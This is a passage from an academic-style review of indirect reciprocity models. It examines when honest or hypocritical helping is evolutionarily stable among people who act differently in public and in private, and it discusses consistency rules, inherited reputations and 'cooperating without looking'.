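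Hypocrisy also has an upper limit if observers reward private help when they see it. A hypocrite who helped a good recipient in private would earn a label worth pb/q̄ with probability q. Refusing remains the better choice only while that return is below c, so hypocrisy is stable only if

q̄/p < b/c < q̄/(pq).

Above the upper limit, a good reputation is so valuable in public games alone that a player will help in private games to protect it, even though nobody else does. If observers ignore or disapprove of private help, a hypocrite has no reason to start helping in private, so the upper limit does not apply.

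A hypocritical community loses help in public games as well as private ones. Observers who use Simple Standing or Stern Judging in both kinds of game give bad labels to people they see refusing good recipients in private, and donors then refuse to help these people in public too. In equilibrium, a fraction q̄/(q̄ + (1 − p)q) of the population has a good label. When half the games are public and q = 0.2, this fraction is 86%. Donors then help in 43% of all games, compared with 50% if they helped in every public game.

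### Helping everybody on one kind of occasion

Two more lenient strategies can also be stable. Donors who follow CCCD help everybody in public but only good recipients in private. Donors who follow CDCC help only good recipients in public but everybody in private.

With only one kind of game, a population that helps everybody cannot be stable, because a bad label then has no consequences. With two kinds, donors can help bad recipients in one because they discriminate in the other. This requires observers to approve of helping bad recipients in the lenient game. Under image scoring, such approval leads to the scoring dilemma, but here observers can give it in one kind of game and withhold it in the other.

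Leniency makes a good label less valuable. Under CCCD, the label makes a difference only in private games, so v is (1 − p)b/q̄. Under CDCC, it makes a difference only in public games, so v is pb/q̄, as it is among hypocrites. In both populations, private help is the least worthwhile act because it earns the label only with probability q.

| Action rule | In public | In private | Value of a good label | b/c must exceed |
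|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDCD (honest) | Help good recipients | Help good recipients | b/q̄ | q̄/q |
| CDDD (hypocritical) | Help good recipients | Help nobody | pb/q̄ | q̄/p |
| CCCD | Help everybody | Help good recipients | (1 − p)b/q̄ | q̄/[(1 − p)q] |
| CDCC | Help good recipients | Help everybody | pb/q̄ | q̄/(pq) |

With suitable assessment rules, honesty and the two lenient strategies all lead to full cooperation. The lenient strategies always need a higher ratio than honesty does, sometimes much higher. With half the games public and q at 0.2, the threshold is 3 for honesty and 6 for both lenient strategies. The threshold for CCCD is much lower when public games are scarce, at about 1.6 if one game in ten is public. CDCC is never stable at a ratio below 1/q, whatever the shares of public and private games.

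The threshold for CDCC is the same as the upper limit for hypocrisy. In both populations, a good label benefits a player only through its effect on public games, so helping in private becomes worthwhile at the same point.

### Where both strategies can last, and where neither can

The table shows how the outcome varies with the public share when the chance of discovery is fixed at q = 0.2, assuming that observers reward help to good recipients on both occasions.

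| b/c | Honesty is stable if p is | Hypocrisy is stable if p is |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | below 0.125 | above 0.286 |
| 3 | below 0.5 | above 0.091 |
| 10 | anything | between 0.022 and 0.167 |

At a ratio of 1.5, neither strategy is stable if the public share lies between 0.125 and 0.286, and only unconditional defection remains. Ohtsuki and colleagues call this result unexpected and attribute it to how a reputation from one kind of game affects treatment in the other.

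When p = 0.2, q̄ is 0.36. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 1.5, a good label among honest donors is worth about 4.2. Helping in private returns a fifth of that, about 0.83, which is less than the cost, so donors stop doing it. A good label then brings help only in the one game in five that is public, and its value falls to 0.83. Helping in public still costs 1, so donors stop doing that as well.

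The gap can exist only if b/c is below 2. As p increases, the honesty threshold rises and the hypocrisy threshold falls, and they cross at a value of 2 − q when p equals q. At least one of the two strategies is stable for every public share if b/c is above 2 − q, but both fail over a range of public shares around p = q if it is below. With q at 0.2, the gap closes when b/c reaches 1.8. If discovery is rarer, b/c has to be closer to 2 for the gap to close.

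At a ratio of 3, the two ranges overlap instead. Between p = 0.091 and p = 0.5, both honesty and hypocrisy are stable, and a donor's best choice in private depends on what everyone else does. At p = 0.3, private help in an honest population returns about 1.36 for every 1 the donor gives up. Among hypocrites, it returns about 0.41. The chance of discovery is the same, but a good reputation is worth less where nobody helps in private.

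A mixed population has a tipping point. If a share x of donors are honest and the rest are hypocrites, a good label brings help in all public games and in a share x of private ones. Private help then pays if

q × b × (p + (1 − p)x)/q̄ > c.

At p = 0.3, honest donors do better than hypocrites when their share x is above about 0.62 and worse when it is below, so a community with a slight majority of honest donors would still turn to hypocrisy. Setting x to 1 in the formula gives the honesty threshold, and setting it to 0 gives the upper limit for hypocrisy. Above that limit there is no tipping point, and even a single honest donor can do better than the surrounding hypocrites.

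When several strategies are stable, Ohtsuki and colleagues map the most cooperative one, arguing that competition between groups, or movement of people between them, is likely to favour it. This is reasonable for populations divided into groups with different habits. But in a single population that starts out hypocritical, nothing in the model raises the honest share to 62%.

When the benefit of helping is 10 times the cost, it exceeds 1/q times the cost, and honesty is stable for any share of public games. Hypocrisy is stable only when public games are rare. Among hypocrites, a larger share of public games makes a good reputation more valuable, and at this ratio it soon becomes valuable enough to justify helping in private games too. More public games therefore undermine hypocrisy at this ratio, whereas they undermine honesty when the benefit of helping is only moderate.

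Ohtsuki and colleagues tested their theory by simulation at four pairs of values for the share of games that are public and the chance that a private game is observed, all with b/c at 5. With both values at 0.25, honesty is stable when b/c is above 1.75 and hypocrisy is stable between 1.75 and 7, so either can last. With 80% of games public and 10% of private games observed, honesty is stable only above 8.2, so only hypocrisy lasts. Swapping the two values leaves the overall observation rate at 0.82 but reverses the result, because hypocrisy is then stable only above 8.2. With both values at 0.8, hypocrisy is stable only between 1.2 and 1.5, since a private refusal is almost as conspicuous as a public one.

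Making more games public can leave the community as a whole worse off. With q = 0.2 and b/c = 3, as before, honesty is stable when 40% of games are public but not when 60% are. If an honest community makes this change and hypocrisy takes over, donors help in about 54% of games instead of all of them, even though observers see 68% of all acts instead of 52%.

### Donors who cannot tell the occasions apart

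These results are consistent with the finding in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* that the observation rate cancels out. Without public games (p = 0), the overall observation rate q̄ equals q, so the honesty threshold q̄/q is 1, however small q is. Because every game is then private, refusals are as likely to be observed as the acts that would repair the damage, and the observation rate cancels out.

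Now restore the mixture of occasions but blindfold the donor, so to speak. Public and private games still occur in shares p and 1 − p, and observers still see all of the former and few of the latter, but donors have no idea which kind they are in. Helping then earns a good label with the average probability q̄. In a population that helps good recipients, the label is worth b/q̄, as before, and so the expected return on helping is

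q̄ × b/q̄ = b.

Helping is advantageous whenever b exceeds c. This holds for any p and any q above zero, including combinations where donors who can tell public games from private ones would all defect.

An honest population offers the same average reward whether or not donors can tell public games from private ones. With p at 0.5 and q at 0.2, help returns about 1.67b in public and 0.33b in private, which averages to b because the two kinds of game are equally common. Donors who cannot tell them apart face this average and help, while those who can tell help only in public, where the reward is larger. Observers miss equally many acts in both cases, so hypocrisy is profitable because donors can tell which acts will be missed.

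The ability to tell private occasions from public ones can leave everyone worse off once it is common. If nobody has it at first in the community with 60% public games, where b is 3 and c is 1, everyone helps, and each person gains 2 for every pair of turns, one as donor and one as recipient. The first person who learns to recognise private occasions gains about 0.05 more by refusing to help on them. If everybody learns this and the population becomes hypocritical, the gain per pair of turns falls from 2 to about 1.07. At a ratio inside the gap, the same change would end all cooperation.

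Real donors are usually somewhere in between. The night road looks empty, but someone may be standing at a dark window, or the stranded motorist may turn out to know half the village. Let x be the chance of discovery on occasions that look private. Honest donors will help on those occasions if

b/c > q̄/x.

With half of all games public and q at 0.2, perfect recognition makes x equal to q and gives a threshold of 3. If one in ten of the occasions that look private is really public, x is 0.28 and the threshold falls to about 2.1. If a quarter are really public, the threshold falls to 1.5, and if half are, appearances carry no information and the threshold is 1. Occasional misjudgement thus makes private help much easier to sustain. A community in which people are often observed when they think they are alone can sustain honesty at lower ratios than one with clearer signals.

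Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, make a similar argument verbally. They start from error management theory, which holds that when one mistake does more harm than another, selection favours making the less harmful one more often. A meerkat that runs from every alarm call wastes some time on false alarms, but one that stays put may be eaten. Similarly, someone who helps when nobody is watching loses what they gave up to help, while someone who refuses because they wrongly believe nobody is watching may damage their reputation. Raihani and Bshary suggest that because people can never be sure they are unobserved, selection may have favoured a psychology that makes them behave most of the time as if somebody were watching. Gossip strengthens the argument because it can spread news of an act to people who weren't there.

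In the 2015 model, a donor who helps unnecessarily loses c, and one whose refusal is discovered loses b/q̄, so the second mistake loses b/(q̄c) times as much as the first. If b/c is 3 and q̄ is 0.6, it loses five times as much, and a donor should help if the chance of discovery is more than one in five. A slight possibility of being observed is therefore not enough in this example, although Raihani and Bshary write that it might be. It is enough only if the benefit is very large compared with the cost, or if bad labels last a long time because observers see few acts of any kind.

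Raihani and Bshary recount a similar dispute over repeated games. Delton and colleagues simulated people who could not be sure whether they would meet a partner again, and found that selection favoured cooperating even in encounters that turned out to be single ones. Their agents either always defected or played tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move. Defecting against tit-for-tat in the first round was a very harmful mistake, because both partners then defected for as long as they kept meeting. McNally and Tanner objected that the advantage of cooperating would shrink if agents could forgive a defection or make up for one. When Zefferman added such strategies to the simulation, the advantage of cooperating in apparently single encounters fell sharply, and in some cases selection favoured defecting instead.

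The same objection applies to reputation, and it is stronger when a larger share of games is public. Helping when no one seems to be watching is worthwhile only if a discovered refusal does lasting damage to a person's reputation. Where public games are frequent, a person can restore a good name almost immediately by helping in front of others, much as a forgiving partner lets a player recover from a defection in the repeated game. The argument from uncertainty is therefore strongest in communities where most dealings are private and a bad reputation lasts.

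## Which rules of judgement support honest and hypocritical strategies

The thresholds for honesty and hypocrisy apply when observers judge every act they see by the same rule, either Simple Standing or Stern Judging. But observers may judge public and private acts by different standards. The neighbours might take a rescue on market day for granted, but praise one they hear about that happened at night. Ohtsuki and colleagues therefore allowed the second-order rule for public games to differ from the one for private games. There are 16 possible rules for each type of game, so they looked for stable action rules under all 256 combinations.

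### Where the counts come from

Honesty (CDCD) is stable under 9 of the 256 combinations and hypocrisy (CDDD) under 48. The two lenient strategies, CCCD and CDCC, are each stable under 3. Ohtsuki and colleagues found these counts by a systematic search, but a short argument also gives them.

A second-order rule consists of four verdicts, one each for helping and refusing a good recipient and for helping and refusing a bad one. For donors to help good recipients, observers must approve of helping them and disapprove of refusing them. For donors to refuse bad recipients, observers must not apply the same pair of verdicts to acts toward them, or helping them would benefit donors just as much as helping good recipients. This excludes one of the four possible pairs of verdicts on acts toward bad recipients and leaves three rules, Simple Standing, Stern Judging and Shunning.

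Honest donors discriminate both in public and in private, so any of the three rules can apply in each setting, which makes nine combinations. Hypocrites discriminate in public but refuse everybody in private. Refusing everybody can be their best choice under any of the 16 private rules, so the three public rules give 3 × 16 = 48 combinations. Donors who follow CCCD help everybody in public, so observers must reward public help to bad recipients as much as public help to good ones. Only image scoring does that, and it can be combined with three private rules, which makes three combinations. CDCC also has three, with the public and private rules swapped.

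The 48 combinations differ in how well they protect hypocrisy. Seven of the 16 private rules reward private help to at least one type of recipient, and the upper limit on b/c for hypocrisy applies only under those seven. When the simulations in *Coevolution of social norms and cooperation in public and private situations* let the rules evolve, the public rule usually became Stern Judging, but no particular private rule prevailed if private acts were almost never revealed. This would be expected if hypocrisy takes hold and any private rule can support it.

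All nine combinations that support honesty are among the 48 that support hypocrisy. Observers therefore cannot rule out hypocrisy just by adopting the right standards. Under those nine, the benefit-to-cost ratio, the share of public games and the chance of discovery determine which of the two strategies can last.

Ohtsuki and colleagues also raise the possibility that observers are indifferent to public help but reward private help when they hear about it. This might discourage showing off, but donors would stop helping in public because it would earn them nothing. Under such standards, a strategy of helping good recipients in private and nobody in public can be stable, at the same threshold as CCCD. If half of all games are public and observers see one private game in five, the benefit must be more than six times the cost.

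### Why image scoring supports no discriminating strategy

The scoring dilemma returns if observers use image scoring on both kinds of occasion. A donor who helps can then expect a return of v in public and qv in private, whoever the recipient is. Depending on how these returns compare with c, the best choice is to help everybody, to help everybody in public and nobody in private, or to help nobody. Honest donors, hypocrites and both kinds of lenient donor all distinguish good recipients from bad ones on at least one kind of occasion, so none of them makes the best choice.

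A population that helps everybody cannot last either, because a good label brings no extra help there. The same is true if donors help everybody in public and nobody in private, which leaves unconditional defection as the only strategy that can last.

### How much help each combination produces

With Simple Standing on both kinds of occasion and rare errors, nearly all honest donors are in good standing and nearly all games end in help. Hypocrites do much worse. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.2, observers see 60% of all acts, made up of the 50% that are public and a further 10% that are private. A hypocrite earns a good label from every public act, but from a private refusal only if the recipient was bad. If g is the share of people in good standing, it settles where

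0.6g = 0.5 + 0.1(1 − g),

which gives the earlier figures of about 86% in good standing and help in about 43% of games.

Other private rules change this result. Since hypocrites never help in private, only a private rule's two verdicts on refusal affect their labels, so the 16 private rules fall into four groups of four. The table gives the share of games that end in help among hypocrites for the same p and q when errors are rare.

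| Private refusal of a good recipient | Private refusal of a bad recipient | Simple Standing or Stern Judging in public | Shunning in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 50% | 50% |
| good | bad | 50% | 25% |
| bad | good | 43% | 25% |
| bad | bad | 42% | 0% |

Hypocrites help one another most when observers excuse private refusals, because nobody then loses public help for refusing in private. But if observers excuse private refusals to help a good recipient, donors have no reason to help that recipient in private. Honesty is possible only if observers condemn such refusals, although this lowers help among hypocrites from 50% to 43% of games.

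Honest donors achieve full cooperation under eight of their nine combinations of rules. The exception is Shunning in both public and private games, where bad labels spread until half of all donations fail, as also happens when all games are public.

Using a different rule in either public or private is enough to prevent this, because donors who refuse to help a bad recipient in that setting can then be labelled good. How well this works depends on how often observers see donors in that setting. With an error rate of 3% and the same p and q, 97% of honest donors are in good standing if observers never use Shunning, 96% if they use it only in private, and 86% if they use it only in public.

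Honesty can be stable under Shunning and still produce little help. *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies* (Santos, Santos and Pacheco, 2016) reports the same result for small populations where every act is public. In a population of 50, Shunning protected discriminators from invasion, but most of them had bad labels and refused to help one another. The paper concludes that a rule should not be judged only by whether it keeps the discriminating strategy stable.

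### Testing the predictions by simulation

Ohtsuki and colleagues ran deterministic simulations at four pairs of values for p and q, with b/c at 5. Strategies spread or declined according to their payoffs alone. Observers used Simple Standing on both kinds of occasion and assigned the wrong label 3% of the time.

In the pairwise tests, one action rule started with 99% of the population and a rival with 1%. The rival counted as a successful invader if its share was above 1% after a long run. In further tests, all 16 action rules competed at once, starting either with equal shares or with one rule at 99% and the other 15 sharing the remaining 1%. All the results matched the thresholds' predictions of which strategies are stable.

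Starting a rival at 1% of the population tests whether a strategy withstands rare invaders, but not how large a share the rival would need to displace it. For populations with only two strategies, that share can be calculated from the simulation's assumptions.

| p | q | Honest donors displace defectors above | Hypocrites displace defectors above | Honest donors displace hypocrites above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
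| 0.25 | 0.25 | 21% | 37% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 21% | 22% | never |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 21% | never | 13% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 21% | 26% | any share |

Without errors, honest donors do better than defectors once their share exceeds c/b, whatever p and q are. Nowak and Sigmund found the same threshold for discriminators under image scoring. Hypocrites need a larger share, (c/b) × (q̄/p), because being seen refusing in private damages the reputation they earn by donating in public. Errors of 3% raise both thresholds slightly.

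At (0.25, 0.25), where honesty and hypocrisy are both stable, honesty is easier to reach. Honest donors take over a population of hypocrites if they start as 16% of it, but die out if they start as 1%. At (0.8, 0.1), honest donors can still displace defectors, but hypocrites then displace the honest donors. At (0.1, 0.8), a population that starts out hypocritical ends up with unconditional defection instead of honesty, because helping in public isn't worthwhile among hypocrites there and honest newcomers are too rare to change that.

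### Getting started from defection

In every row of the table, a rare honest donor among defectors loses because almost nobody rewards a good label. The same problem occurs with the equal start. Half of the 16 action rules help good recipients in public and half help bad ones, and the same is true in private, so a good label brings no advantage at first and every act of help is a loss to the donor.

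The problem is not limited to this model. *A norm knockout method on indirect reciprocity to reveal indispensable norms* (2017) calls it challenging to explain how cooperation forms while people judge by many different rules.

In small populations, a rare strategy sometimes spreads by luck, which can allow cooperation to get started among defectors. Santos and colleagues simulated populations of 5 to 130 people. With 50 people and a benefit five times the cost, populations under Stern Judging spent most of their time in cooperative states. For roughly half of that time they followed a mirror-image strategy, helping people labelled "bad" and refusing people labelled "good", which works equally well because the labels have no meaning of their own. Simple Standing did less well because it could not prevent populations of unconditional helpers from drifting into defection. The simulations show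 that small populations can escape from defection, but because all acts were public, they do not show whether those populations would become honest or hypocritical.

### Competition between groups

Ohtsuki and colleagues rely instead on competition or movement between groups to favour the most cooperative stable strategy. Such competition would have a difference in payoff to act on, since when p is 0.5 and q is 0.2, members of a hypocritical group gain less than half as much as members of an honest one.

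Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, simulated this kind of competition among 64 tribes of 64 people each. Every tribe had its own third-order assessment rule, and the rules and individual strategies were random at the start. Within a tribe, people copied successful members. Occasionally two tribes came into conflict, and the loser's rule shifted toward the winner's. The tribes had typically reached their highest average payoff after 9,000 generations. Stern Judging emerged as the dominant rule in 500 runs for each value of the benefit. It did so whether the conflict depended on average payoffs, a contest of endurance or several other mechanisms.

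*Coevolution of social norms and cooperation in public and private situations* reports simulations with both public and private games. In some of them, cooperation fell almost to zero in the early generations because defectors did best within every group. It then spread slowly as groups with more cooperators won the rare conflicts. Competition between groups can therefore start cooperation where selection within a single large population would not.

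In *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022), individuals imitate successful people's strategies or move to their groups, and Stern Judging again does best against the other well-known rules. This supports the suggestion that movement between groups can replace conflict between them.

These results may not carry over to honesty and hypocrisy. Pacheco and colleagues explain which assessment rule wins, but honest and hypocritical groups can share the same assessment rules, so a defeated group of hypocrites could adopt the winners' rules and remain hypocritical. To make the group honest, the winners would have to bring in enough honest donors to pass the tipping point, which is 16% in the first row of the table. In the tribal simulations, each member of a losing tribe had a 0.5% chance of being replaced by someone from the winning tribe, so about one person was replaced every three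 conflicts. Pacheco and colleagues note that even with all acts public, tribes could get trapped in less cooperative strategies if nobody migrated. Repeated migration might eventually make a hypocritical group honest, but replacing the whole group would be much more reliable.

*Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (2012) finds that competition between groups can preserve cooperation even where defectors would invade a single group, but only if it removes invaded groups much faster than new mutants appear. For direct reciprocity, *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (2022) points out that dividing a population into small groups may make cooperative groups less likely to emerge in the first place.

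The assessment rule that competition favours can depend on the environment. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* considers two groups of discriminators who judge by different rules. A favourable environment tends to benefit the rule that does better in dealings with outsiders, while a poor environment tends to benefit the rule that better maintains cooperation and reputation within the group.

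Competition between groups is a plausible reason to expect honesty where the groups are distinct, some are already honest, and winners replace or absorb losers. It is a weak reason to expect honesty in a single large community with settled habits.

### Higher morals or calculation

Ohtsuki and colleagues lean toward interpreting honesty as careful investment in reputation rather than as higher morals. They conclude that strategic reputation-building strongly drives the evolution of action rules.

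That conclusion holds for the strategy, but not necessarily for the person who follows it. Donors in the model follow a fixed rule rather than estimating the chance of discovery before each decision, and selection favours the rule if it yields a higher payoff. A driver who stops at night out of conviction and one who stops out of concern for gossip follow the same rule and earn the same payoff. Conviction may even take less effort, since Pacheco and colleagues suggest that simple, unambiguous rules spare people conscious deliberation.

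The two drivers would behave differently if circumstances changed quickly. Suppose that half of all stranded cars turn up on market days, the benefit of helping is four times the cost, and the chance of discovery at night falls from 20% to 5%. The benefit needed to support honesty then rises from 3 to 10.5 times the cost. The calculating driver stops helping at night on noticing the change. The driver with convictions keeps helping at a loss, and private help disappears only as people copy neighbours who are doing better. Moral conviction could therefore explain why private help outlasts the conditions that favoured it, but in this model it couldn't sustain that help indefinitely.

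"Higher morals" is also a flattering description of honest donors, who refuse to help a person with a bad reputation even in private, when few people would know if they helped. Donors who follow CDCC are more generous in private because they help that person too, but their strategy needs a higher benefit-to-cost ratio than honesty does to last.

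## How observers judge donors who behave differently when watched

In the model of Ohtsuki and colleagues, observers judge each act separately. If the neighbours hear that the driver passed a stranded car at night, they call the driver bad, but a rescue on the next market day fully restores the good label. Real neighbours might conclude from the two acts together that the driver helps only for show. Observers who do this use a consistency rule. They remember how a donor acted in one setting, public or private, compare it with what the donor does in the other, and adjust the donor's reputation according to whether the two match.

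### Preferring someone who never helps

In *Evaluation of "Calculating" Helpers Based on Third-Party Observation in Adults and Children*, Kishimoto, Itakura and colleagues (2018) studied how adults and preschoolers judge a "Public-only Helper", who helps only when somebody can see. They compared this character with a "Private-only Helper", who helps only when nobody can see, and with an "Unconditional Non-Helper", who never helps. Adults avoided the Public-only Helper in both comparisons. Preschoolers' judgements were weaker. They liked the Public-only Helper less when the alternative was the Private-only Helper than when it was the Non-Helper.

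Surprisingly, adults preferred a donor who never helps (the Non-Helper) to one who helps only in public (the Public-only Helper). When observers judge each act separately, the Public-only Helper often has a good label and the Non-Helper rarely does. Kishimoto and colleagues suggest that people who notice the Public-only Helper's strategy may disregard that donor's good reputation. But then people would rate the two donors equally, which would not explain why adults preferred the Non-Helper.

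A dislike of inconsistency could explain this result, since the Non-Helper behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. But it cannot explain why adults also preferred the Private-only Helper, whose behaviour depends just as much on the audience. Adults were probably judging motive in that comparison, because someone who helps only in secret cannot be doing it for the reputation.

Children seem to develop this suspicion gradually. According to *Being honest won't pay*, seven-year-olds begin to predict that others will lie for the sake of their reputation, but five-year-olds do not. Children manage their own reputations earlier. In one study the paper describes, children of about five kept most of their stickers and then exaggerated to a peer how many they had shared. Good and Shaw (2022) found across five studies that older children liked a reputation-minded character less than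 younger children did, although the character wanted to appear competent, not generous.

### Simulations in which consistency rules evolve

*Coevolution of social norms and cooperation in public and private situations* proposes how people could have come to judge inconsistency so harshly. Its simulated population consists of many groups. In each generation, every pair within a group plays one donation game, either public or private. Each player has a reputation score. Four genes determine a donor's strategy. In public games, one gene determines whether the donor helps recipients with scores at least as high as the donor's own, and another whether the donor helps recipients with lower scores. The other two do the same for private games.

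Each group shares an assessment rule with ten genes. Eight of them determine whether an act raises or lowers the donor's score, depending on the kind of game, the recipient's relative score and whether the donor helped. The ninth gene applies when the act matches the one observers remember from the donor in the other kind of game, and the tenth applies when it does not. Either can raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged, so there are 2⁸ × 3² = 2,304 possible rules. Observers remember one act per donor for each kind of game and each type of recipient. If they have no remembered act to compare, the last two genes have no effect.

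Players copy the strategies of successful members of their group, with occasional mutations. Rules spread through occasional conflicts between groups, as in the tribal simulations of Pacheco and colleagues. The simulations covered 99 combinations of public shares from 0.1 to 0.9 and discovery chances from 0 to 0.10, with 100 runs of 10,000 generations for each combination.

When q was close to zero, donors helped in public and almost never in private. When q was above roughly 0.05, donors cooperated at almost the same rate in public and in private, and groups evolved rules that rewarded consistency, penalised inconsistency or did both. Penalties evolved more readily than rewards because a reward cannot raise a score that is already at its maximum.

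As a simplified case, suppose every verdict is worth one point, both consistency genes have evolved, and the recipient's score is at least as high as the donor's. These rules then change the donor's score as follows.

| What observers remember from the other kind of game | Donor helps now | Donor refuses now |
|---|---|---|
| Donor helped | +2 | −2 |
| Donor refused | 0 | 0 |

If observers catch a hypocrite refusing in private, they remember the earlier public help and deduct two points. Someone who also refuses in public loses nothing at that moment. This difference matches the adults' preference for the Non-Helper. But the rule treats a mismatch in either direction alike, and observers always see a Private-only Helper's refusals, so it would rank that character below the Public-only Helper, whereas adults ranked the Private-only Helper higher. The simulations therefore explain only part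 of what Kishimoto and colleagues found, the dislike of inconsistency.

The table also shows that even rare sightings of private acts can have a large effect. A hypocrite whose private refusal is remembered gains nothing by helping in public, while an honest donor gains two points each time. If each new sighting replaces the old memory, observers compare each private act with an average of p/((1 − p)q) public ones. This average is 20 when half of all games are public and q is 0.05.

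More public games therefore make private help easier to sustain, and in the simulations private help evolved at lower values of q when p was high. When observers judge each act separately, however, more public games make private help harder to sustain.

### How far the result depends on group contests and memory

Individuals in these simulations copy strategies but never rules, so apart from mutation, a rule can spread only if groups that use it win conflicts. The results therefore show that consistency rules benefit groups, but not why an individual observer would remember and compare donors' actions. In the model, remembering does not reduce an observer's fitness, and everyone in a group agrees. The study also included no simulations without the two consistency genes, so it is unclear how much private help would have evolved anyway.

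Once a group has such a rule, individual payoffs can be enough to keep its members honest. In the model with good and bad labels, suppose observers keep separate records of public and private behaviour, and call a donor good only if the last act they saw of each kind was good. A donor caught refusing in private then stays bad until observers see a good private act, which takes 1/((1 − p)q) turns as a donor on average. Private refusals are discovered with probability q, so the expected loss from refusing is b/(1 − p), which is at least b. Honesty is therefore stable whenever the benefit b exceeds the cost c, for every p and every q above zero, provided that lives are long and mistakes are rare.

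This depends on memory. Let h be the chance that a good public act wipes out the record of a private refusal. Honesty then requires, besides b > c, that

b/c > 1 − p + ph/q.

If h is 1, this is the original honesty threshold, because a good public act always clears the donor's record. With half of all games public and q at 0.05, the threshold is 10.5 if every good public act clears the record, 5.5 if half do and 1.5 if one in ten does. More public games raise the threshold, and so undermine honesty, only if h is larger than q, which means that observers forgive a private refusal often enough after a good public act.

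Observers with long memories do more harm to donors they misjudge. In the same example, a donor wrongly reported for refusing in private would keep the bad label for 40 turns as a donor if helping in public never cleared it, compared with about two turns if it always did.

The 0.05 figure probably also depends on group size. Each player meets every other member of the group once per generation, after which reputations and observers' memories are reset. With half of all games public and q at 0.05, observers would see a player act as a private donor about 1.2 times per generation in a group of 100, but only once every four generations in a group of 20. Smaller groups should therefore need a higher chance of discovery for observers to see enough private behaviour to apply consistency rules.

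### Rare temptations and inherited reputations

A more careful opportunist behaves well on nearly every occasion, including most private ones, and defects only when the gain is exceptional. Albert and Rusch (2013), in *Indirect Reciprocity, Golden Opportunities for Defection, and Inclusive Reputation*, call such an occasion a golden opportunity, a term Robert Frank used for occasions when nobody is likely to notice a defection. Albert and Rusch define it as a game in which a person with a good reputation would gain over a lifetime by defecting, even if everyone else cooperates with people in good standing. Their definition also covers games with unusually high stakes and the last interaction of a life. In their simulations, high stakes create the temptation, and everyone learns of every defection.

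In the first simulation, players met two partners in a lifetime and played a prisoner's dilemma with each. Two cooperators got 12 each and two defectors got 6 each, while a defector who met a cooperator got 15 and left the cooperator with 1. A single defection against someone in good standing permanently ruined a player's reputation. Unconditional defectors therefore earned 3 more than conditional cooperators in their first game but 6 less in their second, and could not have displaced them if every game had had these payoffs. But in a random third of games, the payoffs were four times as high. Opportunists who defected only in those games displaced the cooperators, and unconditional defectors then displaced the opportunists.

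The opportunists made a good reputation less valuable because it no longer secured cooperation when the stakes were high. Hypocrisy leads to defection in the same way when the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) is low.

In a second simulation, players had ten games and the stakes varied continuously. Each opportunist defected when the stakes passed a personal threshold. The thresholds started at seven times the minimum stakes, which only one game in 49 reaches. Opportunists who defected at slightly lower stakes did better than the rest, so the average threshold kept falling until almost nobody cooperated at any stakes.

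Albert and Rusch's remedy is "inclusive reputation", under which children inherit their parent's reputation instead of starting with a clean record. An opportunist can still profit once, but the opportunist's descendants all start with a bad reputation and cannot do the same. With this change, conditional cooperators prevailed in both simulations. Cooperation can survive even if each person plays only one game, where an individual reputation is useless. However, the children of cooperators also inherit the effects of mistakes, which lowers cooperation slightly when errors are rare.

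The "parent" can also be someone other than a biological parent. If people copy those around them, a person's friends are informative too, and Albert and Rusch suggest that this is why keeping bad company damages a reputation. They acknowledge that the evidence for inherited reputation is mostly anecdotal, apart from historical evidence on honour systems, and that many people today would find judging people this way unfair.

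Inheriting a label has no effect on a refusal that nobody discovers. It could help where a refusal can be discovered but lives are short, because selection would then also depend on the turns of the descendants who inherit the label.

A community could instead excuse people who defect under extreme temptation, so that their lapses don't disturb ordinary cooperation. Albert and Rusch doubt that people accept a large gain as an excuse, at least when the partner suffers for it. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (2026) gives a possible reason. In its model, people contribute to a collective effort to show that they will later return someone's trust, even at a loss to themselves. Observers care about what the contribution reveals, so the size of the public benefit does not affect the conditions under which people contribute. When loyalty is in doubt, observers may demand a visible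 sacrifice even from people who claim a legitimate excuse.

### Helping without checking the cost or the audience

The way a person reaches a decision gives observers useful evidence of how that person will behave under temptation. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) analyse this in *Cooperate without looking* with an "envelope game" between two partners. In each round the first player gets a sealed envelope stating how tempting it is to defect. The temptation is usually low but occasionally high. The first player may open the envelope or leave it closed, and then cooperates or defects. The second player sees both choices and decides whether to end the relationship.

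Suppose that cooperating earns the first player 1 per round and that the relationship lasts ten rounds on average if nobody ends it, so it is worth 10. Defecting earns 2 in 90% of rounds and 30 in the other 10%. A first player who opens the envelope and finds 30 will defect, because 30 is more than the relationship is worth. One who never looks can expect only 4.8 from defecting, and so prefers to cooperate. If a defection harms the second player badly enough, the second player does best to leave anyone who looks, and the first player then does best not to look.

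Cooperating without looking is an equilibrium if the relationship is worth more than the average temptation, but cooperating after looking is an equilibrium only if it is worth more than the largest temptation. When the relationship's worth falls between the two, people can sustain cooperation only by not looking. Hoffman and colleagues also simulated how the strategies spread, using 10,000 random starting points for each of 50 payoff values. The populations settled into the equilibria that the researchers had calculated. One of these is always mutual distrust, in which the first player defects and the second leaves.

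Hoffman and colleagues extend the argument to audiences. In a variant of the game, the first player can look to learn how likely the relationship is to continue. People may then learn or evolve not to consider who is watching, so that others can count on them when nobody is. A driver who checks whether the neighbours are watching before stopping to help gives as much help as one who stops at once, but also reveals that being watched affects the decision.

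Unlike the group contests, this gives individual observers a reason to care about motives. Anyone who might break down on the road at night would want to know whether a driver helps out of conviction or self-interest. Hoffman and colleagues note that Robert Trivers made the same point in 1971, when he warned that a cheat who makes amends out of self-interest may cheat again when unlikely to be caught.

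The envelope game may also help to explain why adults preferred the Non-Helper. Hoffman and colleagues assume that an occasional defection harms the partner more than all the cooperation in between helps, so a partner who cooperates only when it is easy is worse than no partner. In the donation game, a refusal leaves the recipient no worse off, so even a hypocrite's help is better than nothing. But people who rely on promised help can suffer badly when it fails to come, and they would not have relied on someone who never helps. If this is why adults preferred the Non-Helper, they should be more forgiving of Public-only Helpers when little depends on the help.

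The argument requires that people cannot look secretly. Hoffman and colleagues point to slower reactions, larger pupils and revealing questions as signs of calculation. They also cite an experiment in which participants thought better of people who returned a lost wallet without hesitation than of people who hesitated first.

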